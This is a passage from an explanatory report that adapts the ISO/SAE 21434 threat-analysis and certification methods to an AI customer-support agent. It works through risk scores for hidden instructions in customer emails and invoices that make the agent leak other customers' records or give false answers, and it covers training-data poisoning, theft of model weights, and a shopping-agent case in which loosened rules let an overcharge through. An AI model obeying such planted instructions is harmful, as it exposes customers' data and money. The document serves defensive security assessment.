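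ISO/SAE 21434 does not exclude trained models. Tensor (2026), which makes a self-driving car, announced that the testing company Applus+ IDIADA had certified it to the standard and found no non-conformities. But Marques and colleagues point out that the standard has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles, and Krzeszewski's list of changes for the second edition does not mention AI. Wallace Ruiz (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, treats AI security as different from traditional security, with its own threat model. He sits on the ISO working group that is responsible for the standard and could add AI requirements to it.

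The headlamp's camera might use a trained model to recognise oncoming cars. The support agent is a harder case, because strangers write much of its input and it can spend a shop's money. Suppose the company that sells the agent decides to follow the same stages voluntarily.

The concept stage works well. The engineers define the system as the model, its instructions, the order-lookup code, the refund tool and the connections to the shop. They identify harms and attack paths, then set goals, such as preventing anyone from using the agent to obtain another customer's order.

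Supplier management also carries over. Car engineers say a component is developed *out of context* when its supplier doesn't know where customers will use it and has to make assumptions, and the base model is similar. The lamp supplier might assume that a gateway protects the network, and the base model's supplier might assume that a person will review anything the model does with money. The support company has to find out what its supplier assumed and whether those assumptions hold for an agent that issues refunds by itself.

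An interface agreement could then cover the supplier's checks for poisoning, how quickly it will report a new attack and how much notice it will give before withdrawing the model. If the supplier hosts the model, the agreement should also forbid it to change the model without warning, since the support company's test reports would then describe a model that is no longer in use. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get any of these terms, in which case it should record what it does not know as a risk, and perhaps choose another supplier.

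Updates and incident response are in some ways easier than for a car, because the agent runs on servers. The company can disable refunds within minutes or return to last week's model without having to reach thousands of vehicles. But the criticism from Grimm and colleagues matters even more here, because the company may never find out exactly why the model obeyed an attacker. If refunds suddenly triple, the company's plan should let staff switch off the refund tool as soon as they notice, before anyone has identified a vulnerability.

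### A requirement that no test can exhaust

The usual test methods give much weaker evidence that the agent does not follow instructions hidden in a customer's attachment than that the lamp switch rejects forged messages, even though the two requirements look similar.

Equivalence classes work for the switch because the same few lines of its program handle every message with a wrong code. If the switch rejects some of them, testers can reasonably expect it to reject the rest. The model has no such lines, so it may ignore a hidden instruction in English but follow the same instruction in Portuguese, or follow it only when the invoice is long. Boundary values don't help much either, because testers cannot see where the model switches from ignoring an instruction to following it. Error guessing still works, and an experienced attacker on the test team may be the company's best resource.

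The company can measure how often the agent fails. If testers try 300 randomly chosen hidden instructions and the agent obeys none of them, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate for instructions of that kind is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. But even at a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers also don't choose instructions at random, and will reuse whatever wording worked.

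Limits in conventional code, such as the order-lookup check and a cap on refunds, do not have this problem. Engineers can test them much as they test the lamp switch, so for the most serious harms they can trace each goal to a requirement and each requirement to a test.

Code of this kind cannot protect every goal. A hidden instruction might make the agent falsely tell a customer that the shop does not accept returns, and no simple code can recognise every false sentence. For that goal, engineers can include in the cybersecurity case a measured failure rate, a description of how hard the testers tried to make the agent fail, and a reason why the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineers should not claim that the agent meets the requirement in the way the switch does.

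### Training data without a supplier

An interface agreement needs somebody to sign it, but the base model learned from text by huge numbers of people who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. The customers whose conversations the support company uses for fine-tuning have not promised anything about their messages either.

The company can instead make an internal team accountable. VDA notes that a company can manage internal suppliers in the same way as external ones, so the team that prepares the data could sign an agreement with the team that trains the model. The data team would promise to record where each conversation came from, remove suspicious ones and keep a copy of every training set. It still could not guarantee that the data is clean, but investigators could search the records and copies if the agent later misbehaved.

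The company would have to design these records itself, because none of the 34 work products on VDA's list is a record of training data. The standard also defines an incident as a situation "in the field", and Grimm and colleagues observe that this could exclude anything that happens during development. An attacker who poisons the training data does so before the new version is in use, so the company should write its own definition that lets its response team act on poisoning it discovers before release.

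### Retraining reopens finished work

When the lamp supplier corrects one function in the switch's software, its engineers can usually work out which other functions depend on it and repeat the relevant tests. Fine-tuning can change any part of the model's behaviour, so engineers need new evidence about that behaviour for each version.

The company does not have to start again from nothing, though. A reasonable rule would be:

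| Work product | After each round of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| System definition and goals | Keep, unless the agent gains a new tool or new access |
| TARA | Review, and revise if the data has a new source or an attack has become easier |
| Tests of the order-lookup code and refund cap | Keep, if nobody has changed the code |
| Tests of the model's behaviour | Repeat in full |
| Validation of the whole agent | Repeat with the tools and a test shop connected |
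| Cybersecurity case | Replace the old results and reconsider the conclusion |
| Release report | Write a new one |

Software can run many of these tests overnight and reject a version that fails. People still have to read unexpected answers, invent new attacks and decide whether the case holds. If that takes two engineers three days, weekly fine-tuning would take more than half their working time, and the company might do better to retrain the model monthly.

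## How is a threat turned into a risk rating?

Engineers cannot defend a product equally well against every attack, so they have to decide which ones to deal with first. Clause 15 of ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a method for this, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A TARA rates the risk of each threat from 1 to 5, based on how much harm an attack would do and how easily somebody could carry it out. It uses ease instead of probability because a new product has no history of attacks from which to estimate a probability, and attackers change their approach once a defence works.

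### The steps of a TARA

The engineers first identify the **assets**, the parts or data worth protecting, and the property of each that matters, such as its integrity. For each asset, they describe a **damage scenario**, the harm to a road user if the asset loses that property, and a **threat scenario**, what could cause the loss.

They then rate the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational (part of the car stops working properly) and privacy. These ratings depend only on the consequences, so even a sophisticated laboratory attack on an interior light has a low impact. The standard addresses harm to road users, but a company may add categories for its own losses (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

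Engineers next consider the **attack paths**, the sequences of actions that would bring the threat about. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents a software tool for this work and rates a path by its hardest step, because the attacker has to complete every step. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest path, because the attacker needs only one.

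The engineers combine impact and feasibility into the risk value. The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. Marques and colleagues reproduce the standard's ratings for two threats to the headlamp system:

| Step | Forged lamp request | Flooded network |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and property | The lamp request; integrity | The camera's messages about approaching cars; availability |
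| Damage scenario | The lights go out at night and the car hits a tree | The lights stay dipped |
| Attack path | Bluetooth, navigation unit, gateway, lamp switch | Driver's phone, Bluetooth adapter in the diagnostic connector, gateway, lamp switch |
| Impact | Severe (safety) | Moderate (operational) |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low |
| Risk value | 4 | 2 |

In Breier and Hou's experience, many companies reduce every risk rated 3 or more. Such a company would have to reduce the risk of the forged request but could accept the risk of the flooding.

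### Points for the attacker's effort

A company can choose how to rate feasibility. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), a paper on modelling attacks, lists the three approaches that the standard recommends. The simplest is based only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network gets a high rating, one from nearby (within Bluetooth range, for example) medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical contact very low. Another approach is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. This approach also includes how complicated the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something.

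The most detailed approach adds up points for the attacker's effort. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the method that laboratories use for Common Criteria evaluations. A European research project called EVITA adapted it for cars in 2009, according to Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*. Breier and Hou give the standard's example values:

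| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke items: 9 |

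Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and work out how to exploit it. The window of opportunity reflects how freely the attacker can reach the target. A higher point total means a harder attack, so 0 to 13 points is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

These values are examples that a company may replace. The version of the scale in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives 10 points for an attack lasting up to six months, while the standard's example gives 17. That difference alone can move an attack from very low feasibility to low.

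The standard also offers two examples of how to combine feasibility with impact. One is a table:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, give the other, which is a formula:

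risk = 1 + impact × feasibility

In the sample scale, impact is 0 if negligible, 1 if moderate, 1.5 if major and 2 if severe. Feasibility is 0 if very low, 1 if low, 1.5 if medium and 2 if high. The risk rating is 1 plus impact times feasibility, so a severe impact with high feasibility gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

If the company rounds fractions down, the formula and the table agree on fifteen of the sixteen combinations. The exception is a severe impact with very low feasibility, which gets 2 in the table but 1 from the formula, because the formula multiplies the impact by zero when feasibility is very low. A company can use either, or a scheme of its own.

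### Two threats to the support agent

The company that sells the support agent can use the same method to rate two threats. In the first, a shop forwards its customers' emails to the agent. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the agent looks up other customers' records and includes them in its reply. In the second, an attacker breaks into the company's server and copies the model weights. The inputs below are illustrative, and the email case assumes that engineers have not yet limited the agent's lookups to one customer.

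| | Email leak | Stolen weights | Stolen weights, with better attack tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
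| **Total** | **4** | **34** | **11** |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |
| Impact | Major | Severe | Severe |
| **Risk by the formula** | **4** | **1** | **5** |

The email attack is easy because anyone can write to a shop at any time, and advice on wording hidden instructions is public. If anyone can download the base model, the attacker can also practise on a private copy. Breier and Hou describe a similar advantage for someone who buys a car part from a scrapyard and attacks it at home, with no time limit and no risk of discovery.

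Stealing the weights would do more damage. A competitor could sell a copy of the agent, and the thief could search the model for customer details it memorised in training. But the company expects an outsider to need months of expert work to get in, so the theft gets the lowest rating. Using the table instead of the formula would raise the rating only to 2.

That order of priority is sensible, since the company should fix a hole that anyone can use before one that takes an expert six months. But the rating is reliable only if the list of attack paths includes the easiest one. Suppose any engineer at the company could copy the weights to a laptop. A dishonest engineer would need less than a day (0), some proficiency (3), restricted knowledge (3), an easy window (1) and standard equipment (0). The total of 7 means high feasibility, and since the easiest path sets the rating, the risk is 5. Breier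 and Hou similarly point out that, in a car, a costly test of whether an expert could extract a key from a chip is of little use while the same key can be read through an open debugging port.

The choice of method can matter just as much. Under the approach that considers only the attacker's location, a break-in over the internet gets a high feasibility rating because it is a network attack. The same theft would then have a risk of 5 instead of 1, even though nobody has changed the system or learned anything new about it.

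That approach can also produce ratings that are far too low. It rates the feasibility of every attack that requires physical contact as very low. The CVSS approach does the same, because such an attack can score at most 0.91 and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components, all of which succeeded and required physical access to a unit. Both approaches would have rated all ten very low. The researchers chose the ten for their purpose, so the result doesn't show how often the approaches make this mistake.

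### Why ratings age

The last column of the table shows what could happen if AI tools found weaknesses and wrote attack code for the thief. The work would then take a proficient attacker a week with ordinary equipment. The total falls from 34 to 11 and the risk rises from 1 to 5, although the protection on the company's server is unchanged.

A smaller improvement would be enough to change the company's decision. If the tools reduced the time only to a month, the total would be 21, feasibility would be low and the risk would be 3. If they reduced it to a week, the total would be 18 and the risk 4, even if the attacker still had to be an expert with specialised equipment. Time has a large effect because the scale assigns 4 points to one month and 17 to six.

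Ud din and Ahmed simulated an attack on a lane-keeping system in which false position readings slowly steer the car out of its lane. One version required confidential design data and scored 21 points, which is low feasibility. The researchers then replaced the design data with a statistical model fitted to recordings of the car's network traffic. The car left its lane by about the same distance, but the attack now scored 8 points, which is high feasibility, and the risk rose from 3 to 5. More than half of the 13-point drop came from no longer needing inside knowledge. The researchers assigned the points themselves and used ordinary statistics, not an AI agent, but the example shows how learning from data can replace secrets that a defender was relying on.

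Ratings can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes an attack. Breier and Hou consider an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a chip while it checks whether its software is genuine. The first attacker may need up to six months to find the right position and timing, and scores 27 points. A follower who has read the publication and owns a similar unit needs about a week and scores 11. A follower working in a garage scores 15, and a thief who has to remove the unit from someone's car and put it back unnoticed scores 21. The same chip therefore gets all four feasibility ratings, depending on who attacks it and when. For a major impact, the risk ranges from 1 to 4.

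The points also don't account for whether anyone would notice the attack. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the best monitor flagged their new attack in only 2.4% of readings, while cruder attacks set off alarms in 66% to 100%. The standard's table still gave four of the cruder attacks the same risk of 5. The researchers propose multiplying impact and feasibility by the share of the attack that goes undetected. This might suit a car that can switch to a safe mode when an alarm sounds. It would be a poor guide for the support agent, because an alarm can't undo the leak once the agent has emailed out a customer's address.

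### Guarding against a rating that is too low

The obvious remedy is to repeat the assessment. Breier and Hou would reopen a rating when the design or the likely attackers change, when engineers add a new secret or security check, or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. The support company should also reopen it when attackers become clearly able to automate more, which is easy to miss because nothing in the company's own system has changed. Czekster warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time somebody finishes updating it, and argues for generating such models continuously while the system runs.

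Another remedy is to set a minimum rating for severe harm at the level where the company acts. The standard's table already gives any threat with a severe impact a risk rating of at least 2, but this makes no difference to a company that acts only on risks of 3 or more. The support company could rate any such threat at least 3, however hard the attack looks. It would then have to reduce the risk of weight theft or have a manager approve an exception. However, engineers may spend money on attacks that never come, and a team short of time may be tempted to rate a severe harm as only "major" to escape the rule.

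Breier and Hou propose treating a low feasibility rating as a claim that needs evidence. An engineer who rates an attack's feasibility as very low is asserting that the product strongly resists it, whether or not anybody has checked. Under their rules, a hardware defence earns no points until the required evidence exists, and a description of the defence is not enough. For some attacks, the team may accept a supplier's summary of an evaluation. The team needs test results from realistic hardware when the impact is major or severe and the attack would either expose many vehicles or defeat a check on which other protections depend. Breier and Hou also rate an attack by what someone would need to repeat it once it is known, because cars stay on the road for more than a decade and attack methods spread. Smart card evaluators already score the first attacker's work separately from the work of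 repeating the attack, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

The same rule would change the rating for the stolen weights. The company scored time at 17 points because it believes nobody could get in within a month. If no outside team has tried, the company should score time much lower until a penetration test supports a higher score. A test only provides evidence about attackers as capable as the testers, so the company would need to repeat it when attack tools improve.

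### Assurance levels and targeted feasibility

The ISO and SAE working group has been developing two additions to the TARA in a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. A **Cybersecurity Assurance Level** (CAL) sets how thoroughly engineers should work on a particular goal. A **Targeted Attack Feasibility** (TAF) sets how hard an attack should be once the defences are in place.

The 2021 standard describes four CALs in an annex, and the new document reduces them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. Engineers choose the level for each cybersecurity goal based on its impact and where an attacker has to be to carry out the attack. Wooderson explains that the requirements under a goal inherit its level, and that a component serving several goals takes the highest. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), from an industry association for secure devices, lists four things that can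 vary with the level: which activities engineers perform, how deeply, how formally and how independently. At a higher level, a team might add penetration tests or use more methods to derive its test cases.

A CAL should stay the same when attackers improve, because it does not depend on the points scored for the effort an attack takes. Engineers may also consider other stable facts about the design. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, assigns the highest risk of this kind to a unit that communicates directly with other vehicles, and a lower risk to an immobiliser behind a secure gateway. At the support company, the agent that reads strangers' emails resembles the vehicle communication unit, and a training server on an internal network resembles the immobiliser.

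A CAL is attached to a cybersecurity goal, and engineers write a goal only for a risk they have decided to reduce. The severe impact of stolen weights would warrant a high CAL however few attackers could manage the theft. But if the TARA gives the theft a risk of 1 and the company accepts it, there is no goal and therefore no CAL. The company therefore needs a minimum risk rating for severe harm before assurance levels can help. Krzeszewski also lists the TARA among the activities that do not scale with the CAL, so a more dangerous product would not automatically get a more careful risk assessment.

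TAF gives a supplier a specific target, because "reduce the risk" is too vague an instruction. TAF 1 means feasibility should fall to medium, TAF 2 to low and TAF 3 to very low. The support company's email leak has a major impact and high feasibility, so its risk is 4. To lower it to 2, the company needs TAF 2, which means at least 20 points on the example scale.

Conventional code that returns only one customer's records might reach that target. If an expert needed up to six months to find a flaw in it, the attack would score 23 points (17 for time and 6 for expertise), even with public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions probably wouldn't reach the target, because an attacker can keep rewording them and may succeed within days. Setting the target first would let developers compare the two defences before building either.

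TAF will appear in an annex, as guidance only. Wooderson says it is hard to define CALs the same way for a whole supply chain, because a test that suits a chip may make no sense for a complete car. He suggests separate profiles for carmakers, component suppliers and chip designers. The project started in November 2022 and has been delayed. In October 2026, Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication". Once published, it will be valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three.

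### Risk ratings for AI components

Few researchers have published a full TARA of a machine-learning component. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carried out one for the neural network that interprets camera images in a self-driving car. They started from five known weaknesses of such networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar scenes and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and asked how an attacker could exploit each. They combined the TARA with the equivalent analysis for accidents, because the same weakness can cause a crash with or without an attacker.

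The researchers rated five threats as high risk, three as medium and one as low. The high risks included a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road, and manipulated images that an attacker adds to the training data. They considered poisoning the data easier than using the sticker, which requires the attacker to get physically close. This ranking depends heavily on where the training data comes from. A carmaker that records all its own images has some control over them, while the support company trains on messages that anyone can send.

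Pavlitska and colleagues gave all their ratings in words such as "high" and "medium" and did not assign points for time or expertise. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or review by other experts. Points might not have solved the problem, because Schröder and Breier concluded in a 2024 study, cited by Breier and Hou, that a single value could not express an attacker's effort. They studied attacks on machine-learning models for automated driving and measured the damage separately from the effort.

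The closest published analysis to the support agent uses a different scoring system. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They identified 48 threats and scored them with AIVSS, a system for rating vulnerabilities in AI. Eight threats were rated "high" in at least one of five agent setups. No complete public deployment was available, so the researchers built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

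In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue states that the purchase may require authority to spend up to $80. The part of the agent that should flag this accepts the explanation because a recent change to its instructions loosened its rules. The user approves the request, and the merchant charges $80. Every digital signature is valid, so an analyst who looked only for broken encryption or stolen passwords would find no attack path.

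Aviv and colleagues scored each threat separately for every setup in which it applied. The support company could do the same, because a shop that lets the agent issue refunds faces a different risk from one that only lets it answer questions. A single TARA would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Do different analysts reach the same rating?

The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from methods other than the TARA. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ten ways of attacking a system from easiest to hardest. Most ranked one attack as fairly easy, but it still received every rank from 1 to 10. Nine of the ten attacks received at least eight different ranks.

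Experts agree more when they have detailed scoring rules and broad categories. Aviv and colleagues asked eight raters to apply the researchers' rules to threats from a set of 25, and 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the reference answer. The raters were given the threats, whereas analysts doing a TARA must find the threats and attack paths themselves, which gives them more chances to disagree.

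Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two assessors rated the strength of AI security controls in 30 instances, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their scores were the same in 60% of cases and within one level of each other in 96.7%. They tended to disagree when a project's documentation described a control without direct evidence that it was in use. The researchers used the lower score in unclear cases.

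In a TARA, a one-level disagreement between analysts can decide whether the company acts. For a severe impact, the standard's table gives a risk of 3 if feasibility is low and 2 if it is very low. A company that reduces risks rated 3 or higher would add defences under the first rating but sign to accept the risk under the second.

There is less evidence on the vehicle method itself. Breier and Hou cite a 2022 paper by Greiner and colleagues, written from a car supplier's perspective, which reports that the point system produces inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Marques and colleagues re-rated the forged lamp request with their own method, which takes its inputs from a public catalogue of attacks, and got a risk of 3 instead of the 4 in the standard's example. Breier and Hou hope that their explicit rules will make ratings more consistent,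 but they have not yet tested this with independent teams.

The support company can test its scoring by having two engineers score the same threats separately and then compare results. Suppose one gives the stolen weights 34 points and the other gives 18, because they disagree about whether a break-in would take six months or a week. The average, 26, still counts as very low feasibility and would hide the disagreement. The engineers would do better to hire a penetration tester for a week and see how far they get.

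## What does a certificate prove?

A shop that wants to buy the support agent can't repeat the company's risk assessment or hire a penetration tester for every supplier, so it will probably ask for a certificate, a written statement by an outside body that the company meets a standard. Sellers publicize these certificates. Intercom, which sells an AI customer-service platform in the same market as the example company, announced in *Building trust through responsible AI* that it was among the first platforms of its kind with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. How much the shop learns depends on who checked the company and which part they checked.

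### Who checks the checkers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A **certification body**, usually a private company, audits the client and issues the certificate. An **accreditation body** checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Many countries have a single national accreditation body. These bodies assess one another so that customers abroad can accept a certificate issued under any of them.

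When Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it named both the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that had accredited Schellman, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A buyer should check that the certifier is accredited, because a firm without accreditation can also sell certificates.

Three standards govern certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification of any management system. It forbids a certification body from consulting for a client on the system it certifies, and the people who decide whether to grant the certificate may not be the ones who did the audit. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security, including how long an audit should take. This depends mainly on the number of people who work within the certified scope, and for a company of ten the starting point is about five days of an auditor's time. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules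 for AI management systems, such as what the audit team has to know about AI. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement, so the audits for the earliest AI certificates took place before the final rules existed.

### From the first visit to renewal

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents. At the support company, these would include the scope, the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits. The auditors then decide whether the company is ready for stage 2 and plan what to examine there.

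In stage 2, auditors look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. An auditor might choose the risk of hidden instructions in invoices, ask the head of product why she accepted the residual risk, and then check the release records to see whether testers ran the invoice tests.

The auditor can't open every record, so she takes a sample. Suppose the company released 50 versions of the agent last year and two went out without the invoice tests. If she picks eight releases at random, she has a 70% chance of missing both (42/50 × 41/49). A good auditor improves those odds by asking questions. If she learns that only one person could run the tests, she will ask for the releases from the weeks when that person was on holiday.

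When an auditor finds that the company has not met a requirement, she records a **nonconformity**. It is *major* if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and *minor* if it does not. One unsigned treatment plan would be minor. If the company had started weekly fine-tuning and never considered whether that changed its risks, the nonconformity would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities with a common cause can also count as a major one.

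Before it issues a certificate, the certification body has to verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while it still has known faults to fix, and the certificate won't list them.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, as Dhiman notes. ISO/IEC 27001 certificates follow the same cycle. A surveillance audit is shorter than the initial audit and covers only part of the management system. A fuller recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires. Between audits, the certification body depends largely on the client to report major changes. If the support company fine-tunes its agent every week, it will release about 150 versions during the life of one certificate, while the auditors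 will visit perhaps three or four times.

South Korea's national scheme follows the same schedule of three-year certificates and annual reviews, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Song Kyunghui, the head of the country's privacy regulator, has criticised the scheme's "snapshot approach" of judging a company at a single moment, The Asia Business Daily reported in *ISMS and ISMS-P System Improvement Meeting*.

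### Breaches outside the scope

A company chooses which parts of its business to certify, but attackers can get in through the parts it leaves out. South Korea provides two large examples. Its ISMS-P certificate covers both security and privacy and, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, follows the model of ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion, ISO/IEC 27002.

The mobile operator SK Telecom held this certificate when attackers obtained data on more than 23 million users, including the keys that authenticate SIM cards. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that SK Telecom had stored the keys unencrypted. The certificate covered only customer services, such as the T Membership programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. The privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) and told it to get the affected network systems certified.

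A rival operator, KT, had a similar gap. Attackers copied the credentials of a femtocell, a small base station that boosts the signal in a home, and used them to connect their own devices to KT's network for almost a year. Data on 16,647 subscribers leaked, and 368 of them suffered fraudulent payments. According to PIPC (2026), the regulator's own account, KT's certificate covered some of its IT services, and the regulator recommended extending it to the telephone network.

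The auditors may have made no mistake in either case, since nobody had asked them to examine the networks. The same could happen with AI. In their CEDAR-42001 study, Surve and colleagues invented an operator, Meridian Robotics, that leaves its communication network outside the scope, although that network carries the commands that stop its robots.

A broad scope doesn't guarantee security either. The online retailer Coupang has a certificate for all its services, but it leaked the details of about 37.55 million people. According to *초유의 제재 나오나⋯쿠팡 ISMS-P 인증취소 절차 돌입* (안, 2026), a report on the Korean news site inews24, the agency that runs the scheme has scheduled a hearing for 9 December 2026 on whether to revoke the certificate, which would be the first revocation since the scheme began in 2018. Revocation could cost Coupang money as well as harm its reputation, because the regulator can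 count a certificate in a company's favour when it calculates a fine.

The shop should read the scope line on the certificate first. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate also identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors used. The shop can ask for that document to see which controls the company left out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have certified

Both companies have certificates for both standards, but the scopes they publish differ:

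| Company | Standard | Scope on the company's own pages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | The API (through which developers use its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu; a later list adds ChatGPT Business |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Listed in a help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |
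| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | Listed in the same article; the 2025 announcement refers only to the company's AI management system |

OpenAI gives the scopes of its AI and security certificates on its security page, and its *Product compliance status* (2026) is the later list. The security certificate is narrower, and its stated scope does not name the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT, which the AI certificate covers. This matters because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most of the detail on security to ISO/IEC 27001.

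Anthropic puts its list under commercial products and refers customers to a separate article for its consumer versions. To find the exact scope, readers have to check the certificates, available through the company's trust portal.

The published scopes also leave unclear whether the certificates cover every copy of a model's weights that could be stolen. OpenAI's API needs copies of the weights to answer customers' requests, so the security certificate presumably covers those copies. But the company may also keep weights on the computers where it trains new models, and a thief might want an unreleased model more than one already on sale. A scope of "API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services" doesn't show whether the auditors examined those computers. A customer could ask for the Statement of Applicability, which OpenAI lists on its trust portal, but that document is a list of controls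 and may not identify every system.

Anthropic described its AI certificate as independent validation that the company had "implemented a comprehensive framework" for managing risks. This fairly describes what an AIMS audit covers, but it does not mean that Schellman tried to make Claude misbehave.

### Declaring, certifying and testing

Certification of a management system is one kind of conformity assessment. A company can also make a **self-declaration**, in which it states that it meets a standard without having an outside body confirm this. This costs little, and the support company could repeat it after every round of fine-tuning. The shop would have to trust the company's statement, although a company that signs a false declaration may face legal consequences.

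In the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, a company assesses itself against five areas of technical control, and a certification body verifies its answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned.

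Product evaluation under the Common Criteria is at the other end. The developer writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and tries to break in. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7, and a higher level means that the evaluation was more thorough, not necessarily that the product has more security functions.

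| | Self-declaration | Management-system certification | Common Criteria evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The company | An accredited certification body | A licensed laboratory and a national authority |
| What they examine | Whatever the company chooses to check | Records, interviews and a sample of the work | One version of the product, including attempts to break in |
| After the agent is fine-tuned | The company can issue a new declaration | The certificate stays valid | The result no longer applies to the new version without further review |

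The last row shows the difficulty with AI, because the certificate that remains valid after fine-tuning comes from auditors who never tested the agent. Laboratory testing would give the shop much better evidence, but it can take months, and the company may have replaced the tested version many times by then.

The support company could have a laboratory evaluate only the conventional code around the model, such as the order-lookup check and the refund cap. That code rarely changes, and the laboratory's methods suit it. The certificate would then mean that this code will not release another customer's order, whatever request the model sends. It would provide no evidence about the agent's replies to customers. The least predictable part of the system would be outside the certificate, as with KT's telephone network, but this time the buyer could see the boundary in the security target.

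### Adding a grade to the pass

An ISO certificate carries no grade, so a company that barely passed gets the same document as one that far exceeded the requirements. Surve and colleagues designed CEDAR-42001 to keep the auditor's finding on each requirement and report additional information alongside it.

The method has two stages. In the first, an assessor answers the 159 audit questions, and software applies 26 rules to classify each answer as a conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor nonconformity or a major nonconformity. If there is too little evidence to decide, the assessor marks the question as not assessed. An unmet requirement counts as major if, for example, the problem is organisation-wide or affects safety.

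In the second stage, each finding gets four additions:

- **Location:** the part of the system that the finding concerns. This can be the organisation's governance or one of seven technical layers, from physical machinery and sensors to the AI's decisions and the people who supervise it.
- **Maturity:** a level based on five scores from 0 to 4, for documentation, consistent practice, monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers.
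- **Target:** the maturity level that the risk calls for.
- **Action:** what to do next, such as correct a fault, collect evidence or strengthen a practice that already conforms.

Suppose, for example, that the support company's engineers run the release tests before every release and keep the results, so the auditor finds conformity. But nobody compares the results over time, and the share of hidden instructions that the agent obeys has risen from 1% to 4%. The low monitoring score would keep the practice below the target for an agent that can spend a shop's money. The company would get a recommendation to track the trend, whereas an ordinary audit might have recorded only a pass.

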